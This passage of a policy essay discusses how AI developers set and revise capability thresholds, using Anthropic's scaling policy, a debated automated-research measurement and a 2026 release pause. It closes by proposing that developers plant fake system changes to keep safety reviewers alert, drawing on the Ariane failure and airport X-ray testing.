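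Developers can also change a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for itself and a set of industry-wide recommendations that it says it cannot commit to following alone, because a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones in the lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily have taken it for a binding promise.

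Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to judge. The company considers it met if AI progress reaches twice its previous rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. In its August report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

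The argument over 1.97 and 2 shows that a precise threshold helps little when the measurement is uncertain. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards, so it was sensible to let expectations count. The July change therefore did not let the company avoid the threshold, but outsiders cannot see all the forecasts behind the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

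Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold, since they keep learning about the risks. A company could make it harder to revise one just for convenience by publishing its result under both the old and new definitions for at least one review. Anthropic's public log of changes already makes this comparison easier.

Reviews can also become routine. The Ariane programme's reviews had dealt successfully with thousands of potential problems, yet Lions counted the review process as a contributory factor in the failure because reviewers never fully analysed the limits of the navigation software. The engineers assumed software was correct until someone found a fault in it. People who check AI models could easily start to assume the same after several reviews without a problem.

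Airport security has a partial remedy for this. Its X-ray machines sometimes add a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, to keep staff alert and measure how many weapons they miss. An AI developer could do the same by occasionally giving its reviewers a description of a made-up system change that clearly invalidates one earlier result. If they approve it without noticing, the developer can learn before the next real change that its recent approvals may be unreliable.
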